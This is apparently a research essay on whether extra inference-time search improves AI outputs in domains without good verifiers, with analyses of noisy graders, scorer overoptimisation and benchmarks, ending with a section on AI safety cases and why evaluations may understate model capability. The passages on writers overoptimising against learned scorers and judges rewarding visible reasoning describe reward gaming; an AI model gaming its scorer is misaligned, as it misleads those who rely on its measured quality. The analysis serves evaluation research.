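In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The main findings concern how the models reason about commitment, escalation and misperception, so they too don't show how much search improves strategic plans. Even a study that varied the amount of reasoning would need a way to score the strategies, because a model that beats another model in a simulated crisis may have found a strategy that works only against language models. Payne argues that such simulations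 are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

### Business plans and real businesses

Researchers can also have people judge written plans. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and concluded that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This finding concerns the models' ability and does not show how much search adds. Investors' opinions may also predict success poorly, as expert ratings of research proposals did in the experiments by Si and colleagues. A better test would vary the number of plans a model chooses from and compare its choices with how the businesses later performed.

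In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to have either a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide for five months. The mentor had no statistically significant effect on average revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those doing poorly ended up about 8% worse off.

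The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice the entrepreneurs selected and how they carried it out. This is roughly what we would expect if the entrepreneurs acted as the scorer, since a better judge gets more out of the same suggestions. But stronger entrepreneurs may just be better at carrying out any advice, and subgroup results are less certain than an overall average.

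The trial compared having the mentor with not having it. It did not test whether the mentor would help more if it searched through fifty ideas instead of giving its first, so the lack of an average effect is no evidence that more search would fail. The mentor also ran on GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

### Planning in an inaccurate simulation

A planner without a rulebook can use a language model to predict what would happen next. Each prediction may contain an error, and later predictions build on that error.

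Suppose the true values of different plans have a standard deviation of σ, and the simulation adds an independent error of σ/2 at each of d steps. The errors add up to a standard deviation of (σ/2)√d, so the correlation between a plan's simulated value and its true value is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + d/4)

Under the best-of-N formula, choosing among 16 plans gains 1.25σ if the simulation runs for 4 steps, 0.79σ for 16 steps and 0.35σ for 100 steps. At 16 steps, the chosen plan appears 3.95σ better than average, which is five times its real advantage, because the planner has partly selected for errors that made the plan look better, as happens with an overoptimised scorer.

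Averaging many simulations of each plan would remove most of this random error, but not the error from a false assumption that favours some plans over others, such as that rivals never cut their prices. That error repeats at every step, so it grows with d instead of √d. With the same numbers, the gain at 16 steps would fall to 0.22σ.

The calculation leaves out the main reason to look far ahead: some investments take a long time to produce benefits. In practice, the best planning depth is shorter when the simulation is less accurate. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) gives some support for this. The system it describes plans fewer steps ahead on web tasks because they are uncertain, and its accuracy fell when the researchers removed its control over how far to plan. Training still led it to plan further ahead overall, so longer plans can help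 when a system can judge when to stop.

In *CEO-Bench*, rivals can match 20% to 50% of a company's general product improvements, but find it harder to copy improvements aimed at one group of customers. A planner whose simulation left out this copying would spend too much on general improvements, and its imagined lead would grow the further ahead it looked. Simulated suppliers can also mislead a planner. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu point out that the suppliers in *Vending-Bench*, which a language model plays, can reward unrealistic promises. A deep search against such suppliers would probably favor plans that make more of these promises.

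In Han, Qian and colleagues' *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), models managed a lending company's finances for 132 simulated months. They could request cash-flow projections, which were only as good as the assumptions the model supplied. In one run, Qwen3.5-397B formed an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the company's records. It reinforced the plan with repeated forecasts for two years and put off raising money until the company had almost run out of cash.

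Han and colleagues used one scaffold for all eleven models, so they did not measure how much additional analysis improves results. Two finance professionals who ran the same company averaged $152 million on the benchmark's valuation score, compared with $79 million for the best model. The professionals requested information only about once every five months. In 94% of months, they used their one permitted action to close the books, which replaced outdated estimates with the company's actual figures.

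## Can noisy graders hide real gains?

Noisy graders can hide real gains. If search produces the better answer in 70% of comparisons, but the grader is right only 65% of the time, the measured win rate will be 56%, and a small experiment will usually be unable to detect the gain. Some graders of fiction and research ideas are about that unreliable. But grading errors can also make gains appear where there are none, and they are not the main reason for the flat HealthBench curve.

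### Losing a gain and failing to see it

During a search, a scorer selects which draft of the library-book story to keep, so its mistakes make the chosen draft worse. These mistakes lower ρ in the best-of-N formula, and better measurement afterwards can't restore the lost quality. A grader compares the finished draft with an ordinary one without changing either, so readers still get the improvement even if the grader's mistakes keep it from showing in the reported figure.

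Suppose search truly wins a share w of comparisons, and the grader picks the better answer with probability a. The grader reports a win for search when search won and the grader is right, or when search lost and the grader is wrong:

observed win rate = wa + (1 − w)(1 − a)

With w = 0.7 and a = 0.65, this is 0.455 + 0.105 = 0.56. The lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 6, and the number of comparisons needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. The table assumes a true win rate of 70%, a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect:

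| Grader's accuracy | Observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 50 |
| 78% | 61% | 150 |
| 73% | 59% | 230 |
| 65% | 56% | 540 |
| 60% | 54% | 1,220 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Small gains are much harder to detect. If search produces the better output 55% of the time, detecting that gain takes about 780 comparisons with a perfect grader and about 8,700 with a grader that is right 65% of the time.

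The formula assumes the grader is equally accurate on every pair and doesn't favour either method. But close pairs are harder to grade, as Chakrabarty and colleagues found in their editing experiment. A grader's accuracy on clearly different texts therefore overstates its accuracy on two drafts from one model.

If a grader marks too high as often as too low, its errors don't change the expected difference in average marks between two methods. They only make that difference harder to distinguish from zero.

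### How often graders are right

*LitBench* uses pairs of stories that people wrote for the same prompt on a Reddit forum, and counts the one with more upvotes as better. The researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that extra time on the site couldn't explain its lead. On 2,480 such pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the voters 73% of the time, GPT-4.1 70% and Llama 3.1 8B 58%. The best reward models the researchers trained for this task reached 78%, but a reward model that reasoned before judging reached only 72%.

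Claude's accuracy did not carry over to stories written by AI. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Readers chose the reward model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories, so using it as the grader would have produced a win rate of about 50% no matter how much selection had helped.

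The readers' narrow preference could mean that the reward model was a poor selector or that the readers were noisy graders. Under the bell-curve model, if every reader reliably recognised the better story, ρ would be only about 0.06. If each reader were right 65% of the time, the reward model would have picked the better story in about 77% of pairs, and ρ would be about 0.22. Each pair had between 10 and 13 readers, so the individual votes could help separate the two explanations. If readers mostly agreed on each pair but often rejected the reward model's choice, the reward model was a poor selector. If readers split almost evenly on most pairs, either the stories were about equally good or tastes differed.

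Experts don't always agree either. *LitBench* cites Teresa Amabile's 1982 work as evidence that expert writers agree closely when they rank poetry and prose, but the three raters in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* agreed only loosely. The paper's figures imply that two raters' scores correlate at about 0.33. Averaging the scores of more raters can still give a reliable result. At that correlation, the average scores of two separate panels of ten would correlate at about 0.83.

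Reviewers of research ideas may agree even less. In the study by Si and colleagues, the two halves of the reviewers agreed 56.1% of the time. If both halves were equally accurate and made independent errors, each was right about 67% of the time. A grader that accurate would need about 400 comparisons to detect a true win rate of 70%.

Graders do much better on tasks with clear answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* The models were 96.5% accurate on average at deciding whether an answer was correct. When they rated the sentiment or toxicity of sentences on a seven-point scale, their ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.11 points. With a 96.5% accurate grader, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 69%.

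Raw agreement can make a bad grader look good. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time, yet it can't detect any improvement. Scott's π corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that passes everything gets a Scott's π of about −0.05, and a perfect judge gets 1. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports that percentage agreement barely distinguished the judges it tested, while π separated them much better.

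### Other ways to miss a gain

A grader can be consistent and still miss improvements if it gives most answers the same mark. In Landesberg's test of chatbot answers, coarse scores left two thirds of the pairs tied. If ties count as half a win and the grader is right about every other pair, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 57%. A grader with 65% accuracy would shrink the gain about as much. Grading the answers again would not break the ties, because a consistent grader would repeat its marks. Asking the grader which of two answers is better can help. In a test with two answers per prompt, direct comparison raised the share of the possible gain that the grader captured from 21.1% to 61.2%.

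Marks can also bunch near the top of the scale. If a grader gives nine out of ten to any competent story, its scores can show that search fixed a bad draft but not that it turned a good draft into an excellent one. Better models make this problem worse, because more of their drafts already earn a nine.

The grader may also be a weaker model than the writer. *Judging the Judges* found that smaller models were worse judges even on simple tasks where people agreed. In medicine or research, a weak grader may mark down a correct point because it doesn't know the relevant fact. Such errors depend on the quality of the answer, so they don't average out over many answers.

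Rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, make grading more consistent but can reward coverage over quality. A rubric for the library-book story might ask for a late book, a scene at the desk and a reason for the forty-year delay. Once a draft has all three, a better ending doesn't raise its score. The same rubric can exaggerate gains, because a model that reasons for longer may include more of the items without writing a better story.

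### How graders create false gains

If the same grader picks the winning answer and scores it, the measured gain includes the grading errors that helped that answer win. In the bell-curve model with ρ = 0.2, the reported gain is five times the real one, no matter how many answers the search compares. Scoring the winner with a second grader would give the real gain on average if the two graders' errors were independent. If they shared some errors, the measured gain would still be too high.

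*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) studies language agents that think continuously while they speak. Scores from a language-model judge initially indicated that this approach improved quality. A judge from another model family, unrelated to the models used in training, reversed the result for all seven agents tested, and the two judges' rankings of the agents were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Hiding the agents' thinking text from the first judge removed most of the advantage for six of the seven. The paper concludes that this judge had largely rewarded visible reasoning and a familiar style.

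Judges from the same family as the model they grade are not always biased. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade models that include Claude Opus 4.7. On 326 criteria, DeepSeek V3.2 gave the same pass or fail verdict as Sonnet 92.3% of the time. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.72 between Sonnet and human raters. Specific pass-or-fail criteria may leave less room for a judge's stylistic preferences than an overall impression does.

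Counting only the highest of several noisy marks also inflates scores. Suppose an answer deserves 0.30, the pass mark is 0.38 and the grading errors have a standard deviation of 0.24, as in the HealthBench experiment. A single answer would pass about 37% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten equally good answers would pass 99% of the time. Correlated errors would lower that figure.

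Some graders also give longer texts higher scores. Before *LitBench* balanced its data, the longer story was more popular in 65% of pairs. A reward model trained on unbalanced data rated the longer story much higher in most cases, and scored only 70% on the balanced test. If extra reasoning makes a model write more, a grader like this will give it a higher score even when readers would see no improvement.

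### What HealthBench could hide

Random grading errors can't explain why HealthBench scores barely rose after the first 16,000 tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues plotted the average score, they counted each run as zero until it first reached its best score, then gave it that full score. The average rose by 0.3 points out of 100 after the first 16,000 tokens, which, with a typical best score of 38, means that about one run in a hundred reached its best score that late. The models had mostly stopped producing new answers by then, so there were few later improvements for a grader to miss.

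The grader could still be missing improvements in the answers the models did give. At the largest budget, newer models did better than older ones on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where the rank correlation between release date and score was 0.87. On HealthBench, the correlation was 0.07. The models may not have become much better at medical advice between May 2025 and March 2026, but a weak grader or an incomplete list of criteria would produce the same pattern. The correlation is also imprecise because there were only six models. Bunching at the top of the scale is an unlikely cause, since the median best score was 0.38 and no run with feedback reached a perfect score.

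The researchers regraded some of the submissions with two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose grades correlated at 0.78. They measured GPT-4o-mini's errors using only the 271 submissions, about half of the sample, on which the stronger models' grades differed by no more than 0.15. The other half was probably harder to grade, so the estimated standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's errors, 0.24, may be too low.

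Even that much noise would hide modest gains. If grading error were the only source of variation, an experiment would need about 9,000 answers from each method to reliably detect a one-point rise in average score. With 500 answers from each, it could reliably detect only gains of about four points or more.

To find out how much resubmitting helps, researchers could pick each run's best answer by GPT-4o-mini's marks, then have another grader compare it with the run's first answer. Any gain that came from lucky marks should largely disappear. To find out whether GPT-4o-mini is too weak a grader, they could have stronger graders mark older and newer models' answers. If the newer models then scored higher than the older ones, GPT-4o-mini was hiding progress. If they didn't, physicians could compare the answers without the list, in case the improvements lay outside it.

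### What WritingBench could hide

Human experts have checked WritingBench scores in a study of a different method. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, trained small models to write from rubrics. The benchmark's own grading model scored the results, and so did four experts who didn't know which model had written each text:

| Model | Grading model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.681 | 0.546 |
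| Qwen3-8B | 0.713 | 0.592 |
| LongWriter-Zero-32B | 0.802 | 0.684 |
| Writer-R1-4B | 0.863 | 0.708 |
| Writer-R1-8B | 0.871 | 0.741 |

The experts gave lower marks than the grading model but ranked the models in the same order. Training raised the 4B model's score by 0.182 according to the grading model and by 0.162 according to the experts. For the 8B model, the gains were 0.158 and 0.149. Qwen models both provided the training reward and graded the benchmark, yet the gains measured by the experts were still about nine tenths as large as those measured by the grading model.

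Smaller differences are much less certain. The grading model scored the two trained models 0.008 apart, while the experts scored them 0.033 apart, possibly because the grading model's scores bunch near the top of the scale. But between LongWriter-Zero and Writer-R1-4B, the gap was 0.061 in the grading model's scores and only 0.024 in the experts'. The experts' scores also contain errors, and the paper's main results give only their averages, so some of these discrepancies may be noise.

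In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, switching on thinking raised WritingBench scores by 0.002 to 0.009 on this scale. Their score for the ordinary Qwen3-8B nearly matched the one in the table, so they probably used the same grader or a similar one. Experts might well have seen a change of two or three points out of 100 in either direction, but are unlikely to have seen a gain as large as the one from training, because the grader can detect a gain of that size.

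The grader can also detect gains from search, so the small gain from thinking doesn't mean that WritingBench scores are insensitive to all extra computation. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the writing models unchanged and gave them feedback based on a rubric for each request. A model could revise its draft up to four times, and if no draft reached the target score, the system returned the one with the highest rubric score. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.864 with this method, compared with 0.796 for a single answer in the main results.

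That gain may partly reflect coverage, since WritingBench also grades each text against criteria written for the request. The experts used the same criteria as the language models, so their scores can't reflect qualities that the criteria leave out. A better test of thinking would be to show readers two texts by the same model, one written with thinking and one without, and ask without a rubric which they prefer. If readers were right 65% of the time, detecting a true win rate of 70% would still take about 540 pairs.

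### Better measurements

Using several graders helps if their errors differ. A majority vote of five independent graders, each right 65% of the time, is right about 76% of the time. This cuts the number of comparisons the experiment needs from about 540 to about 170, but raises the number of verdicts from about 540 to about 860. The tradeoff is worth it when generating an answer costs more than grading it, as with a long agent run. For short stories, having one grader judge more pairs may be cheaper. Running the same model five times helps less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini's two sets of marks correlated more strongly with each other than the two stronger models' marks did.

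A noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect method could get from imperfect graders. If the grader is right 65% of the time, even a method that was better in every comparison would score only 65%, so an observed win rate of 56% understates the real gain. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the lead over 50% by 2a − 1, where a is the grader's accuracy. Here, the 6-point lead becomes 20 points, for a corrected win rate of 70%. But the correction also enlarges the margin of error. With 540 comparisons, the corrected win rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 84%, even if the grader's accuracy were known exactly. If the accuracy were really 60%, the corrected win rate would be 80%.

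Experts who grade blind avoid some of the biases of language-model judges, though they still disagree with each other. *Thomson* describes a study in which experts rated more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system produced each response. They preferred the company's system to each of five competitors overall, clearly on legal questions but less consistently on general ones. The study doesn't measure the effect of search, because the company's system also had access to legal and news databases that the others lacked, but it gives an idea of how many ratings are needed to detect a gain. If the conversations were split evenly among the five competitors, each comparison had about 600, enough to reliably detect a win rate of about 56%.

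Outcome measures replace the grader's opinion with what happened, such as the size of a donation or the accuracy of a forecast. Grader noise can't explain why averaging more than ten forecasts adds so little, because the Brier score involves no judge. But outcomes are noisy too. A sound business plan can fail through bad luck, so researchers still need many questions or repeated runs.

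## Is the limit in the domain, or is a verifier missing?

In creative writing, and probably in research, the sampled answers often include better ones than the scorer selects. In short-range forecasting, extra samples help little, mostly because some events are unpredictable and every run shares the same errors. For persuasion and strategic planning, researchers haven't run the tests that would show whether the limit is the domain or a missing verifier.

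Search may yield little gain for two main reasons. One is a domain limit, where better answers are scarce or don't exist. For example, the future is partly unpredictable, readers have different tastes, and an argument can persuade people only to a limited extent. The other is a missing verifier, where better answers exist among the generated candidates but no available scorer can identify them.

A lack of variety in a model's outputs can look like a limit of the domain. If a model writes sixteen stories about an overdue library book and all of them end with the librarian waiving the fine, choosing among them with even a perfect scorer will yield little improvement, although a human writer could easily think of a better ending.

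### Four tests

Four experiments can help to separate the explanations:

| Test | If the domain is the limit | If a verifier is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pick the best answer from a fixed pool | Their pick is little better than a random one | Their pick is clearly better |
| A better scorer picks from the same pool | No further gain | The gain rises |
| The pool contains more varied candidates | The experts' pick doesn't improve | The experts' pick improves more than the scorer's |
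| The model fuses the candidates | The result is no better than a single answer | The result beats the scorer's pick |

In the first test, fresh readers should compare the experts' pick with a random draft from the same pool. The expert panel can be small. In the retelling experiment, two readers' scores correlated at about 0.33. At that level of agreement, the average score from ten readers would correlate at about 0.91 with the average from a very large group, so ten readers could recover about nine tenths of the headroom.

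Xia and colleagues already have most of the data for this test in their human rankings of sixteen stories per premise. They would only need to show new readers the top-ranked story next to a random one.

The human rankings favour the explanation that a verifier is missing. If the sixteen stories had been equally good, the rankings would have been close to random and no scorer could have consistently beaten another. But when scorers chose from the same pool, people ranked the story picked by the study's reward model above a rival's pick in most cases. The reward model trained on expert edits also found better versions in a fixed pool, and professional writers confirmed that gain.

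Variety is harder to test, because training may have narrowed the range of drafts a model produces. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares very short stories from different stages of training. It concludes that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge. If so, an earlier version of the model might supply more varied drafts for the later version to judge.

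*NarrativeLoom* (2026) tested a story-writing tool with several AI personas. Four creative-writing experts preferred stories written with it to stories written with an ordinary chatbot in 38 of 40 choices. This hints that variety might help, but people wrote the stories together with the AI, so we can't tell how much of the result came from varied suggestions and how much from the writers' own judgement.

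Fusion recovered more of the headroom than reward-model selection in the Thomson experiments, which suggests that the reward model missed useful material in the pool. But fusion also gives the model another chance to write the answer. A good control would have it revise a single draft with the same amount of computation.

### Why choosing with hindsight misleads

Counting the forecast closest to the eventual outcome as the best in the pool makes the headroom look large even when no better forecast was possible.

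Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a model's forecasts average exactly 70%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points between runs. As before, even a perfect forecaster would expect a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who chose the best of sixteen runs after the event would take the highest forecast (typically about 88%) if it happened and the lowest (about 52%) if it didn't. Their expected score would be about 0.10, or about 0.04 with a thousand runs. The apparent room for improvement grows with the number of runs, but all of it comes from knowing the outcome.

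*Think Before You Forecast* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, gives an even simpler example. The outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the two candidate forecasts are −1 and 1. Picking the better candidate after seeing the outcome always gives an error of zero. The best forecast that can be made beforehand is 0, which always has a squared error of 1. Hindsight selection can also do worse than averaging the candidates, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. If the outcome were instead 0, both candidates would be off by 1, but their average would be exactly right. The paper concludes that an improvement from hindsight selection "neither proves a deployable gain" nor estimates what the best combination of forecasts could achieve.

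In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang show that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge hit, can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who trust their instincts do so more often. Most of these extreme predictions fail, but the ones that succeed are often picked as winners in hindsight. Researchers face the same problem if they judge business plans by a single outcome.

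A fair test fixes the selection rule in advance and scores it over many questions. Even then, luck takes many questions to average out. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) reports that a forecaster whose probabilities are 10% off has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. If twenty such forecasters had independent luck, at least one would beat the perfect forecaster over 100 questions about 97% of the time. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows that the winner of a large tournament is less likely to be one of the best forecasters than most people would expect. A developer who tries many selection rules on the same resolved questions faces the same problem, and should test the winning rule on new ones.

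Late outcomes can still be useful for training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained forecasting models on real events that had already resolved, using five scoring rules that in theory all reward a forecaster for reporting its true beliefs. The models differed less in overall accuracy than in the kinds of errors they made. The one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error, meaning that its probabilities most closely matched how often events happened. The choice of score therefore affects what a model learns, but the experiment did not test ways of selecting among one model's forecasts.

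### Learning from an expert's written comments

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that most work on external verifiers for inference-time search has stayed close to maths. In its experiments, one type of verifier was robust to wrongly labelled training examples in maths but less so across 14 mixed domains. Weak results in other domains, including open-ended tasks, may therefore partly reflect how little work has gone into verifiers for them.

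Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to build scorers for two tasks where an expert can judge quality but has little time: writing thousand-word stories and planning the first experiment for a proposed alignment research project. A language model stood in for the expert in both tasks.

For stories, a small model, Qwen3-8B, was both writer and scorer. The writer trained against the scorer until marks from the expert, Claude Opus 4.1, stopped rising. The expert then wrote detailed comments on a new sample of stories, the scorer learned from the comments, and training continued. For research plans, the method was the same, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as writer and scorer and Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

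Ye and Benton first trained each writer directly on the expert's marks, which takes roughly 100,000 gradings. This raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each cheaper scorer recovered:

| Scorer | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Same model with the expert's comments used in its prompt | Up to 35% | Up to 35% |
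| Same model trained on the expert's comments | 80–100% | 100% |

Training the scorer on the comments recovered the full gain with about a third of the expert gradings for stories and a tenth for plans. The reasons in the comments mattered, because when a scorer was trained on a similar amount of data with only the expert's marks, the writer overoptimised against it within 200 training steps each time and soon stopped making real progress.

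These results are consistent with a missing verifier, because the same writer improved much more with a better scorer. But no person checked the gains, and Claude supplied both the feedback and the final marks, so the stories may have improved only by Claude's standards. The experiment also trained the writer, so it doesn't show how well the new scorers would choose among sixteen drafts from a fixed model. Too much training on the expert's marks made the outputs too similar, and searching among such similar drafts would gain little.

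### Pruning a search with a model as judge

*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) kept the model fixed and changed how it searched. The scaffold turned a data table into short reports, each with a chart and a paragraph of interpretation. It described the data, proposed and drew charts, and then wrote the interpretations. With five options at each of three stages, one run could produce up to 125 reports.

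Selective TTS has a judge discard the options it rates lowest after each stage, and uses the freed model calls for more runs. With the number of model calls held roughly constant, discarding 60% at each stage raised the average score from 61.64 to 65.86 out of 100. Discarding options at random lowered the score, so the gain depended on the judges' choices. Discarding 80% did slightly worse than 60%, possibly because the judges for the early stages sometimes rejected options that would have led to good reports.

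The improvement came from removing bad reports. With 60% pruning, the lowest score rose from 11.3 to 32.9, while the highest fell from 85.4 to 84.2. Someone who used only the highest-scoring report would have gained nothing, although the pruned search had fewer finished reports to choose from (578 instead of 1,435).

A language model judge measured the rise in the average score, and people only partly validated that measurement. Before the main experiment, Gan and colleagues chose the judge's instructions by comparing its rankings with those of four people experienced in data visualisation. That check used GPT-4o, while the main experiment used the smaller GPT-4.1-nano with the same instructions, so the human check doesn't fully apply to the judge that guided the search.

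Four annotators then compared low-, medium- and high-scoring reports, with one report from each of five pruning levels in each group. The correlation between the judge's ranking and theirs fell from 0.70 for low-scoring reports to 0.30 for medium-scoring reports and −0.15 for high-scoring ones. In the low-scoring group, the annotators preferred the report from the most heavily pruned search.

The annotators also agreed much less about how to rank the high-scoring reports than the low-scoring ones. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their agreement was 0.79 for the low-scoring reports and 0.13 for the high-scoring ones, below the 0.25 that four people ranking at random would average. The high-scoring reports may have been equally good, which would fit a limit in the domain, or these annotators may have lacked the expertise to tell them apart. With only five reports in each group,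 there is too little data to tell which.

### Learning to combine answers

Fusion would depend less on a separate scorer if the model learned to do it well. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to write several solutions to a maths problem and then combine them into a final one. Only the final solution earned a reward. An earlier attempt got credit if the groups that included it tended to lead to correct final solutions, even if the attempt itself was wrong. This encourages the model to try different approaches instead of writing the same safe solution each time.

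At test time, the SPIRAL model wrote eight solutions, combined groups of four into new solutions, and repeated the process. It scored up to 13.5% higher than a model trained with standard reinforcement learning that used the same procedure. The two models did about equally well with majority voting, so SPIRAL's advantage depended on combining solutions well.

The problems had known answers, so confirming the gain required no human or model judges. Those answers also supplied the reward in training. SPIRAL shows that a model can combine answers without a verifier at test time, but the model needed one in training to learn how. Hamid and colleagues tested only maths, and it is unknown whether the skill carries over to stories or plans. Training on those tasks directly would need a scorer good enough to reward the final answer.

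### Popular taste and expert taste

A learned scorer may capture what most readers like and miss what experts value. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives the clearest evidence for this objection. Graduates of creative-writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who wrote them.

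When the AI models worked from instructions and examples, trained writers strongly preferred the human passages for quality, while general readers preferred the AI passages. The reported odds ratios imply that trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. A scorer trained on general readers' choices would therefore often have picked the passage that trained writers thought was worse.

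*LitBench* examined 50 pairs of stories from its Reddit data and found that the stories with more votes often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. A search guided by those votes might turn the quiet library-book story into a joke with a clever last line.

Scorers can give conflicting results even when both learn from human writing. The reward model trained on expert edits scored 24% on the benchmark by Xia and colleagues, about the same as guessing, since the task is to pick the preferred story from four. Professional writers had liked the choices of this kind of scorer in the editing experiment. The mismatch may come from different tastes, or from using a scorer trained on paragraphs to judge whole stories.

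The story reward model's training data also only partly reflect human preference. Of roughly 100,000 pairs, about 6,000 came from readership figures. About 40,000 were labelled on the assumption that a human-written story, or one guided by human writing, was better than the alternative. A language model labelled most of the rest.

A good scorer may still be possible despite this objection. Experts' taste may be easier to learn than popular taste, because experts agree with each other more. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement on the quality of the human and instructed AI passages was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. At those levels, a scorer that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual trained writer 80% to 90% of the time at best, and an individual general reader about 65% of the time. Differences in taste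 therefore limit how well one text can please everyone, though a scorer trained on a single reader's preferences could do better for that reader.

Researchers have to test a scorer on experts' choices to find out whether it has learned expert taste. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses 500 pairs of stories judged by professional screenwriters. The stories in each pair differ by design in qualities such as dialogue and pacing, so they are probably easier to tell apart than two drafts from one model.

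The literary study also shows that neither explanation covers every case. After fine-tuning on an individual author's books, ChatGPT wrote passages that both groups preferred to the human ones. The original model's writing was therefore not at the domain's limit, but improving it required changing the model. Selecting from the original model's passages, even with a perfect scorer, might never have yielded anything as good.

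### What the evidence favours in each domain

In persuasion, people were persuaded much more in the best conditions than on average, so the audience is unlikely to be the limit. In research, the hand-picked ideas and the trained predictor tentatively suggest that better scorers are possible. In strategic planning, the studies of simulated businesses never tested choosing among several strategies.

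| Domain | What the evidence favours | Test still to run |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | A missing verifier, with some limit from differing tastes | Experts pick the best of sixteen whole stories by one model, and other experts compare it with a random one |
| Long-range forecasting | A domain limit and shared errors over weeks or months; unknown over years | Vary the number of runs on questions that take years to resolve |
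| Persuasion | A missing verifier or a pool of similar replies | Measure replies that use different strategies on separate groups of people, then retest the winner on new people |
| Research judgement | A missing verifier, though some of an idea's value stays hidden until someone tries it | Carry out a trained predictor's picks and random ideas from the same pool, then compare the results |
| Strategic planning | Neither explanation yet | Run sixteen plans in a simulation, then compare the best with a random one under new conditions |

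## Can weak returns support an upper bound in a safety case?

Weak returns can support only the narrow claim that specific search methods, applied to one model, are unlikely to add more than a stated amount before a stated date. They can't support a general upper bound on what the model can do, because a new scaffold can show that a low score understated the model's ability, as one did in cybersecurity in 2024. A model that gains nothing from search may also already be dangerously capable.

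### How an inability argument works

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments that a safety case can use. An inability argument is that a system can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. A control argument is that it can't do it with safeguards in place, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could but reliably won't. The template works through an inability argument for cyberattacks.

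The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer lists the easiest ways it could cause harm, such as helping someone without security training find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer picks proxy tasks, such as hacking challenges, and uses tests with people or expert opinion to estimate how well attackers of different skill levels would do. If an untrained person using the system can't match a cybersecurity apprentice's score, the developer concludes that the system doesn't pose that risk.

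This conclusion holds only if the evaluators got as much out of the model as an attacker could. When the attackers are sophisticated, Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning until they reach diminishing returns.

That stopping rule is risky in domains without a good scorer. Where tests can check the answers, diminishing returns are some evidence that the evaluators have found most of what the model can do. With a weak scorer, returns diminish almost at once, even if the samples include much better answers. An evaluator might stop after sixteen samples just because the scorer couldn't tell them apart.

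### Project Naptime

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still succeed with more training, a better scaffold or a new way of prompting. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best method.

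Their main example is Project Naptime, a scaffold from Google's security team Project Zero. Glazunov and Brand (2024) tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark whose creators had concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. One set of tasks was to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets overlong input overwrite nearby memory. With the original prompt, the model received a whole source file and could give only one answer, with no reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1.

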